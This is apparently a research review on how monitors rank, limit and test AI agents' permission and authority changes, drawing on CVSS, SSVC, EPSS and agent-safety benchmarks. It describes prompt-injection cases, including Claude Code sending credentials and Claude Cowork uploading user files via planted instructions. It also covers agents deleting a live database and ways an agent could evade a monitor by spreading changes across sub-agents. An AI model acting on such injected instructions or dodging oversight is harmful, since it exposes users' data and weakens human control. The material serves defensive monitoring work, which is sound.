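A monitor can also use a rule that ranks one action above another only if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. Like the comparison of reach gains, this rule needs no weights. In the table of four changes, it ranks the read-only role below all the others and the administrator role above the account link. That settles four of the six pairs, leaving the audit alert unranked against the administrator role and the account link.

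A reviewer who disagrees with this ranking must point to a particular rating, and debating that rating is more useful than debating whether a weight should be 3 or 4. The method also shows where the evidence is insufficient.

If one action ranks above another only when it is worse on every dimension, the share of pairs that can be ranked falls quickly as dimensions are added. With four unrelated dimensions and no ties, one of two random actions would be worse on all four only one time in eight. Real dimensions tend to rise together, so more pairs could be ranked than that, but a team with 200 alerts would still have many pairs it couldn't rank.

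### Decision trees

Critics of CVSS developed an alternative called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which uses a few questions to choose an action without calculating a score. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2022), published a version with five questions, including whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how it could affect public well-being. The answers lead to one of four responses: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

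A newer version supports a 2026 CISA directive to federal agencies. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists its four questions:

- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Would the attack give them total control, or only partial control?

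Each of the 16 combinations has a deadline. A flaw that gives total control can wait for the next scheduled upgrade if the other three answers are no. A flaw on the exploited list has a deadline of 14 days, even if it gives only partial control and the other two answers are no. Both flaws have one worrying answer, so counting the worrying answers could not reproduce the table. If all four answers are worrying, the agency has three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

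CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues for decision trees, starting from the point that a decision is an action and has no natural number. CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, and the line between "high" and "critical" is at 9.0, so CERT/CC reckons that a flaw scoring 8.9 is about 60% high and 40% critical. Numbers are more useful when there are data to support them and agreement on how to measure, and CERT/CC thinks vulnerability management has neither. Authority changes by agents also lack supporting data and an agreed way to measure them.

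A company could write a similar table for its agents:

| Did the user ask for the change? | Could it lead to further permissions? | Can the company fully undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Allow |
| Yes | No | No | Allow and notify the user |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Ask an administrator |
| No | No | Yes | Delay and notify the user |
| No | No | No | Ask the user |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Block |

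The read-only role falls in the second row, because the vendor keeps any figures it has copied. The administrator role falls in the last row. Switching off the alert falls in the fifth row, because nobody can recover the events that went unrecorded.

Anyone can check such a table row by row and see why the monitor did what it did. But the table gets long quickly, since four questions with three possible answers each would need 81 rows. It also doesn't rank the actions within a row, so if 50 changes end up under "ask an administrator", the table doesn't show which to ask about first.

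### Putting a price on outcomes

Krisper prefers to use real quantities, which for a company could mean putting a price on each outcome. The company might decide that a payroll leak would cost €2 million and a leak of billing figures €20,000. The monitor can then set its alert thresholds as a bank does, by dividing the cost of checking by the loss. If a check costs €10, the monitor should investigate the administrator role when the chance of a payroll leak is above one in 200,000, and the read-only role when the chance of a billing leak is above one in 2,000.

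The company doesn't need an exact probability for this. Its experts might disagree about whether the administrator role has a one in 100 or a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a leak, but both estimates are far above the threshold, so the answer is the same. Setting prices also makes hidden trade-offs explicit. A company that refuses to price a payroll leak still implicitly prices it whenever it decides how many hours to spend preventing one.

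The method is weaker at ordering a queue. The two estimates for the administrator role imply expected losses of €20,000 and €200, so the role could belong at the top of the queue or near the bottom. Some harms, such as publishing a patient's medical records, are also hard to price, and people can mistake a guess in euros for a measurement.

### One number for a short queue

A team that can review only ten of the day's 200 alerts needs a complete ranking. Partial rankings and decision trees leave ties, and breaking those ties at random or by arrival time also produces a ranking, probably a bad one. This is the best argument for a single score, which only has to place more of the harmful actions in the top ten than the team's current practice does.

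The evidence suggests using scores to rank actions and for little else. CVSS matches its experts' ordering closely, and the two *AgentRiskBOM* formulas agree much better on order than on labels. A monitor could therefore choose the response with prohibitions and a decision table, and use a score only to order the cases that the table sends to a person. It could also calculate the order under several sets of weights. An action that ranks in the top ten under every set deserves a review. If an action moves from fifth to ninetieth, the team needs to discuss the judgement behind the weights that moved it.

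Reviewers should see the separate ratings as well as the combined score. *AURA* (2025) describes a system that combines weighted dimensions into one "gamma score" for each action and keeps the breakdown alongside it. With only the total, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an action scored highly because it had wide reach or because nobody had asked for it.

### Actions that add up

Even a perfect ranking of single actions can miss a harmful series of them. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses the term "session-level action risks" for actions that look reasonable alone but not in light of what has already happened. For example, one agent might read a sensitive file and another might later copy a value from it into an outside form, without either agent being malicious. To catch this, a monitor needs the session's history and the value's source as well as its destination.

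Suppose an agent gives the reporting tool read access to billing data on Monday, customer data on Tuesday, payroll on Wednesday and backups on Thursday, each in a new session. Each grant is about as small as the original read-only role. If the monitor keeps a separate record for each session, no record contains more than one grant. A single record for the reporting tool would show on Thursday that the tool can read everything the company stores.

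A monitor therefore needs to keep running records for identities as well as sessions. Session records help it detect an agent that makes many changes at once, even if the changes benefit different accounts. Identity records should cover both the principal that receives authority and the user on whose behalf the agent acts. Otherwise, an agent could avoid detection by spreading its changes over several sub-agents.

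In an example from Du and colleagues, a price quote contains planted instructions to email the quote to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the company's system. RATION's policy for the task limits who may receive the email, and its running limit on write calls can apply to harmful steps that no specific rule covers.

For permissions, the account should list each grant rather than a total score, so that the monitor can recalculate the grants' combined reach gain. When a role is revoked, the monitor removes it from the account. But revoking a role doesn't erase what the tool has already read, so the monitor should record past exposure separately and not reduce it when a permission ends.

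If an agent's recorded exposure never falls, the monitor might eventually treat everything the agent does as high-risk, because a busy agent will have read a password at some point in six months. Some exposures can reasonably lapse, for instance when the company changes the password. According to Surapani and colleagues, companies can so far detect an excessive build-up of information only by auditing the records afterwards.

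### The chance of reaching an unsafe state

Some researchers use the running account to estimate where a session is heading. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it has accessed (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and how reversible its actions have been (three levels). Twelve ordered rules assign each of the 60 possible states to one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", so the system never adds or multiplies levels from the three scales. A session that reaches "violated" stays at that level.

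This lets a monitor treat the session as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. An agent's earlier actions matter, so this model would normally describe it poorly, but it is more reasonable here because the state already includes the worst of what has happened.

As an invented example, suppose an agent has read payroll data and still has network access. At each step there is a 5% chance that it commits a violation, a 25% chance that it finishes safely and a 70% chance that it stays in the same state. The probability *h* that it eventually commits a violation is

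*h* = 0.05 + 0.70 × *h*,

because it either does so now or stays where it is and faces the same odds again. Solving this gives *h* = 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 17%. A monitor that looked only one step ahead would see 5%.

*ProbGuard* (Poskitt, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a run will stay safe and steps in when that probability drops below a threshold chosen by the user. The tests used traffic rules for self-driving cars and safety rules for agents that act in physical environments. The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds for the physical agents and about 100 milliseconds for the cars, so it is fast enough to run during a task.

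Probability provides a common unit, since 17% means the same for a payroll leak as for a deleted database, although one may do more harm than the other. But the monitor has to estimate the probability of each step from past runs, and those probabilities may change when the company updates the model. Driving violations also occur during the run, whereas an administrator role granted during a task can stay in place for months after the task ends safely. One remedy is to define the unsafe state as something the monitor can observe immediately, such as an outside tool still holding permissions it doesn't need when the task ends. The estimate then covers the chance of excess permissions, but not how often anyone will misuse them.

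### Limiting authority in advance

All these methods assess actions an agent can already take. Some engineers think making the dangerous ones impossible matters more. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends limiting the agent's environment first, for example with a sandbox or restricted network access, and only then trying to influence what the model does within those limits. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, however a monitor rates its actions.

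An internal test in February 2026 supports this view. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor that compares actions with the request is little use here, because the employee had entered the request. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach, would have worked regardless of who asked. Limits can also demand less of people's attention. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%.

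However, containment has also failed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The connection went through because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose key each request carries, which means judging the particular action. The virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from seeing what the agent was doing there.

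Ajar shows how much the precision of a limit matters. A list of permitted tool names had a leakage of 35.5%, worse than any of the five defences, while a list that also fixed the exact arguments had a leakage of only 0.2%. However, Sharma and colleagues had to write the second list from the answer key. Narrowing authority during the task is more practical. When they stopped Progent from updating its policy as results came in, its leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.0%, while the share of needed calls it allowed hardly changed.

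For an agent that manages access, a company could ban administrator roles and make every other role expire after an hour. The monitor would then never have to weigh an administrator role against an audit alert. But the agent must still be able to grant some roles to do its job. If it may grant read-only roles on payroll data, no fixed limit can determine whether a particular tool should have one today, so the monitor has to check what the user asked for.

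## Testing a monitor when harm is rare and appears late

After a company sets its prohibitions, scores and fixed limits, it still has to test how often they produce wrong decisions. This is hard because very few authority changes lead to harm, and the company may learn of the harm months later or not at all.

### One million authority changes

Suppose a company's agents make one million authority changes, and 20 of them lead to harm. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real base rate. Suppose also that the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless changes and misses 17% of harmful ones. Those are auto mode's March error rates, which Anthropic measured on a coding agent's tool calls rather than on authority changes.

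| | Harmful changes | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 17 | about 4,000 |
| Allowed | about 3 | about 996,000 |

About one alert in 240 flags a change that is actually harmful. Catching every harmful change would raise this only to one in 200, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to about one in 120. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only one harmless change in about 60,000.

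The result depends heavily on the guess of 20 harmful changes. With 200, about one alert in 25 would be real, and with two, about one in 2,400. Overall accuracy would not show whether the monitor works, since one that allowed every change would be right about 99.998% of the time.

The company would learn little from testing the monitor on a random sample about the harmful changes it misses. A sample of 10,000 changes would contain no harmful ones about 82% of the time. The company would need about 2.6 million changes to collect 52 harmful ones, the number of overreach cases Anthropic had.

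### What the records leave out

A poor monitor can look perfect simply because some harms are discovered late. Suppose five of the 20 harms come to light within 30 days and the other 15 take up to a year. A monitor that flagged all five early cases and five of the late ones would have a measured miss rate of zero after 30 days and 50% after a year.

Tracing harm to a single change may be impossible. For example, an attacker might need both the PassRole permission that an agent granted on Monday and the RunInstances permission it granted on Thursday. An investigator who blames only Thursday's grant would count a correct alert on Monday as a false alarm.

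Blocking changes also makes the monitor harder to test. If it blocks the 17 harmful changes it catches, the company's records will contain only the three harms it missed, so its miss rate will appear to be 100%. The 17 successes will look the same as the 4,000 false alarms, because no harm occurred in either case.

Zhao and colleagues study how far logs can predict the effects of a change to an agent. One of their examples is an invented run of four tool calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A stricter monitor that ends a run at any score above 0.94 would have stopped this one at the third call. That would have prevented harm from the fourth call but not from the second, and a log that records only whether harm occurred does not show which call caused it. If the monitor instead refused the third call and let the agent try again, the log would not show what the agent would do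 next.

In their sandbox tests, 7,200 logged runs were not enough to decide whether either of two such retry monitors was acceptable. The researchers then restored saved copies of the sandbox and reran only the runs that each monitor would have interrupted. This led to the same decisions as live testing, with half as many agent calls. For a monitor that ends runs, leaving the timing of harm out of the log raised the harm rate that the researchers could guarantee by up to 2.5 times.

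Many tests use people's judgements of danger instead of waiting for harm, as Anthropic did for its 52 cases. These judgements are a reasonable way to measure whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but they don't show how many of the actions would have caused damage. A monitor trained on them will also repeat the reviewers' mistakes about what is dangerous.

Public incident reports contain errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared each of 253 reports of agent incidents with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 reports, usually changing a number, date or model name, and could not confirm seven. Two reports contradicted their sources. One blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

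A catalogue also reflects how people find incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records and noted whether each involved harm to a real party or only a demonstration that harm was possible. Of the 285 records from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, five involved real harm. Of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 did. The overall share of records involving real harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on the mix of sources. The registry doesn't count agents that ran without trouble, so nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate.

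### What small samples can show

The range of about 9% to 30% for auto mode's miss rate (nine misses in 52 cases) is a 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small counts than the usual "plus or minus" formula. At those rates, the monitor would miss between about two and six of the 20 harmful changes in the example. Ten times as many cases with the same miss rate would narrow the interval to between 14% and 21%. At 20 harms per million changes, collecting those 520 cases would take 26 million changes.

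A test without any harm leaves uncertainty as well. If a test finds no harm in *n* independent runs, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84).

When Wang and colleagues rebuild an incident and no agent causes harm, they put an upper bound on the true rate of harm. The bound is about 20% after 15 runs and about 11% after 30. To show that harm follows fewer than 20 in a million authority changes, a company would need about 192,000 changes in a row without harm.

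These formulas treat each case as independent, which is often wrong. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted involved real harm. The ordinary interval is 20% to 29%, but grouping records from the same website widens it to between 15% and 38%. If several of Anthropic's 52 cases came from the same engineer or project, the range of 9% to 30% is also too narrow.

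Tuning a monitor on its own test cases can make its test results look too good, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for this. Anthropic adjusted the first stage of auto mode using results on its overreach test set, and compared different classifier inputs on the same set. The monitor may therefore do worse on new cases.

Small tests are especially poor for choosing between monitors. If a competitor missed five of the same 52 cases, the interval for its miss rate would be about 4% to 21%, which overlaps heavily with auto mode's. Running both monitors on identical cases and counting only those where they disagree makes better use of the data, but four extra catches would still be weak evidence that the competitor is better.

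### How EPSS replaced opinions with outcomes

Security teams faced a similar problem with software vulnerabilities. CVSS rated the severity of each flaw based on expert opinion, but most of the flaws it rated severe were never attacked. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the probability that attackers would exploit a flaw within 12 months of its disclosure. The first model used 16 features and could run in a spreadsheet.

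Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe the third version, which used 1,477 features of each vulnerability, including:

- whether code for exploiting it is public, and whether security testing tools include it
- mentions on social media and on lists of known attacks
- the software's vendor, the type of weakness and keywords in the description
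- its age
- the separate ratings that make up its CVSS score

The experts' opinions are still in the model, but past attacks determine how much they count.

The outcome is any recorded attempt to exploit the vulnerability, successful or not. The records came from four organisations with sensors on networks around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors detected attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities. The sensors can miss attacks that have no detection rule, and they cannot distinguish a criminal's attempt from a researcher's.

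The second version of EPSS shortened the prediction window from a year to 30 days, because companies usually plan their software fixes about a month ahead. To test the third version, the researchers trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every vulnerability as it stood on 1 December, and waited to see which ones attackers tried to exploit by 30 December. A company that fixed every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 58.1% of all vulnerabilities and covered 82.1% of the exploited ones. With EPSS, it could have covered about the same share by fixing 7.3%. The EPSS probabilities were also well calibrated.

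Models like this need maintenance. Empirical Security, which builds the model and sells support for it, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that the third version slowly became less accurate over two years. The fourth, released in March 2025, added malware attacks and detections on individual computers to the outcome data. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the fifth version, released on 15 June 2026, a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited vulnerabilities above others, compared with 0.514 for the fourth on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.

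An outside test of the fourth version was less flattering. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores that each vulnerability had 30 days after publication. They excluded vulnerabilities already on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, and counted which of the rest joined the list in the next 180 days. A team could review only 5% of them:

| Published | Vulnerabilities | Later listed | Number reviewed | Caught with EPSS | Caught with CVSS |
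|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 1,919 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 758 | 3 | 4 |

EPSS was clearly better in 2025, but the later period has too few cases to support a conclusion. Even in 2025, EPSS caught only 40% of the vulnerabilities that were added to the government's list, and fewer than one in 100 of those it selected were added. This test is harder than the developers' own, partly because it leaves out vulnerabilities that attackers are already known to use, which are easy to predict. It also counts only additions to the list, which can come long after the first attack or never.

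### What authority changes would need

A version of EPSS for authority changes would need a counterpart for each part of the system:

| Part | EPSS | Possible version for authority changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A published vulnerability with a shared identifier | A change described in a format that many companies use |
| Features | Public exploit code, vendor, age and others | Reach gain, expiry, the holder's organisation, recent changes to the account, and whether the user asked |
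| Outcome | An attempted attack that a sensor detects | Confirmed unauthorised use of the access that the change added |
| Window | 30 days | The life of the permission and several months afterwards |
| Source of data | Several organisations with sensors worldwide | Permission logs and incident reports from many companies |

The unit is harder to define for permission grants than for EPSS. Thousands of companies run the same flawed program, so an attack on one is evidence about the others, but an administrator role may cover a test system at one company and payroll at another. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS also ignores a company's own safeguards and the damage an attack would do. For permission grants, those two factors may matter more than anything the grants have in common.

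Harmful authority changes are also much rarer than exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 vulnerabilities in December 2022, about 4% of those published. That rate is roughly 2,000 times the illustrative base rate of 20 harms per million authority changes. At that base rate, companies would have to pool about 600 million changes to collect as many harmful examples as the third version of EPSS had.

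The companies could start with a more common outcome than harm, much as EPSS counts attempted attacks instead of successful ones. For example, they could count any time an agent uses a new permission for something outside its task. They would later have to check that this outcome does come before harm, because otherwise they would again be predicting an opinion.

Companies may also be reluctant to reveal who can access what. Organisations share attack data with the developers of the EPSS model on the understanding that only the scores become public. FIRST, the security organisation that publishes the scores, doesn't release the underlying data or code. A similar arrangement could protect companies' permission logs, but outsiders would find it harder to check the model.

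### The risk of a tool and the risk of a call

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a tool can do in general from the danger of using it in a particular case. A tool that runs shell commands is harmless when it lists files for a user, but dangerous when a planted instruction makes the agent use it to find passwords and send them out. Similarly, a tool that grants roles has the same general risk whether the agent grants the read-only or the administrator role.

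STARS scores a tool based on its permissions, description and origin. It scores each call to the tool based on the user's request, the arguments, earlier steps and whether untrusted data could reach a dangerous operation. It then takes a weighted average of the two scores.

The researchers tested this on 3,000 constructed records of tool calls. They used 1,600 for training, 500 for adjusting the system and 450 for a test on familiar kinds of attack. Another 450 tested planted instructions, a kind of attack that the system had not seen before. If a team could review only the 45 highest-scoring calls in each test, it would find about this many high-risk ones:

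| Order of review | Familiar kinds of case | New kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 | 16 |
| Risk of the tool | 9 | 4 |
| Risk of the call | 8 | 24 |
| Both combined | 9 | 25 |

On the new attacks, looking at the particular call helped a great deal, but ordering by the tool's general risk did worse than a random order. An existing scanner that also inspects tools in advance did better, finding about 19. On familiar cases, the extra information made little difference.

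The combined score was poorly calibrated. On familiar cases, its average calibration error was 0.277 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.149 for the tool's risk alone. Giving more weight to the particular call tended to rank more high-risk calls near the top but made calibration worse. A team could use such a score to rank calls in a queue, but multiplying it by a loss in euros would give misleading results.

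None of the records includes an observed harm. Each is labeled allow, escalate or block, which the researchers converted to 0, 0.5 or 1. The target score gives this number a 65% weight and gives the other 35% to rules about the kind of attack, the permissions and the context. STARS therefore predicts how its makers would rate a call. High-risk calls made up 17% of the familiar cases and 36% of the new ones. They are rarer in real use, so there would be far more false alarms.

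### The missing link to later harm

No study published in 2026 appears to link an agent's authority changes to harm that somebody recorded later. Several come close in other respects.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's earlier errors help to predict its later ones. The data were real logs of coding agents, with 52 errors in the 78 sessions held out for testing, and a benchmark with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. On both, a model given information about earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model given only the context. This supports checking an agent more closely after a mistake. But the errors in the logs included failed file reads and false statements about a project, the labels were provisional, and the researchers had tried other versions of the analysis first.

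Wang and colleagues offer the best evidence about causes. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents in isolated environments, each with a control that lacked only the feature the report blamed. In one incident, a coding agent had deleted a company's live database. Tests in the rebuilt version use the live database, while those in the control use a temporary one. Agents wiped the live data in about half of the runs where tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all incidents, agents on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

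A monitor could use such results to look for known hazards. But the harm happens within one short session in a simulated environment, so the method doesn't cover delayed harm, such as when an agent grants a role in March and an attacker uses it in September.

Benchmarks for early warning have the same limit:

- *PASTABench* (2026) marks the first warning sign and the point of irreversible harm in runs that a language model generated.
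- *ATBench* (2026) includes generated runs in which permissions or data from an earlier episode make a later attack possible. This is closer to a delayed misuse of a role, but a model wrote both episodes.
- *JANUS* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 28% of the time when its monitor had only the first quarter of a run, and 7% when it had the whole run.
- *PreAct-Bench* (2026) finds that predicting an unethical action from the start of a run is still hard for strong models, although people do fairly well.
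- *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns its warnings from whether a run finally succeeded or failed, and a run can succeed even though it leaves a dangerous permission behind.

### A study that could measure the link

A sound study would start by logging every authority change, including those that nobody flags and those that the monitor blocks. Each entry should contain the user's request, the permissions before and after, the expiry date, the monitor's score and decision, the versions of the agent and monitor, and the time of any later harm. If the logs were incomplete, researchers would have to rely on case studies without a comparison group.

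Before looking at the results, the researchers should fix what counts as harm and how long they will wait for it. For example, they might count any confirmed unauthorised use of newly granted access within 180 days of the grant. They would then leave out grants less than 180 days old instead of calling them harmless. If several grants made one harm possible, they could mark all of them as contributing but count the harm once. The investigators who trace a harm back to a grant shouldn't know the monitor's scores, since a high score could influence which grant they blame.

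Researchers cannot investigate a million changes in detail, but they could match each harmful change with ten that remained harmless for the full 180 days. The matches should come from similar systems and the same week. Suppose 12 of 20 harmful grants had no expiry date, compared with 20 of 200 matched harmless ones. A missing expiry date would be six times as common among the harmful grants (60% against 10%). With only 20 harmful cases, the true figure for harmful grants could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

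Researchers should not match on the feature they want to study. If they match each harmful administrator grant with ten harmless ones, the comparison cannot show whether administrator roles are dangerous. The matched sample also has an artificial base rate of harm, one in 11, so researchers need the full log to work out how many alerts would be real.

To learn whether blocked changes would have caused harm, the company has to allow some of them. It could choose a random 5% of the flagged changes that can do little damage, such as read-only access to test data, and allow them with a short expiry and close logging. Each allowed change would represent 20 flagged ones. If the monitor flagged 3,000 such changes, the company would allow 150. If none of those caused harm, the harm rate for this kind of change could still be as high as 2.5%. The company would need about 920 harmless results to show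 that the rate is below one in 240.

Watching the changes closely may itself prevent harm, so the results could make the flagged changes look safer than they are. A company should never release an administrator role this way. For dangerous changes, it could restore a copy of the system with fake data and let the agent continue from where it was blocked. That would show what the agent does with the role, but not whether an attacker would later find it.

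Researchers should compare monitors at a workload a real team can handle. Suppose a team can review 500 of a million changes, 20 of which are harmful. Picking 500 at random would find a harmful change only about once in 100 tries. If the company's existing rules find three of the 20 harmful changes and a new monitor finds six, the new monitor looks useful, although its true detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The comparison should use changes made after the developers finished adjusting the monitor.

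At a fixed workload, tied ratings also become a problem, as Martinuz and Ceravolo found with CVSS in the 2025 data. Only 241 vulnerabilities scored above 9.8, and 3,743 were tied at 9.8 for the other 1,678 places. The researchers broke ties by publication date, but another choice could have changed the result. The possible range is

fewest caught = *a* + max(0, *r* − (*T* − *q*))

most caught = *a* + min(*r*, *q*),

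where *a* is the number of later-exploited vulnerabilities above the tie, *r* the places left, *T* the number tied and *q* how many of those attackers later exploited. With *a* = 3 and *q* = 6, CVSS could have caught anywhere from three to nine. EPSS's 16 is better than any of these, so its lead in 2025 didn't depend on how the researchers broke the ties.
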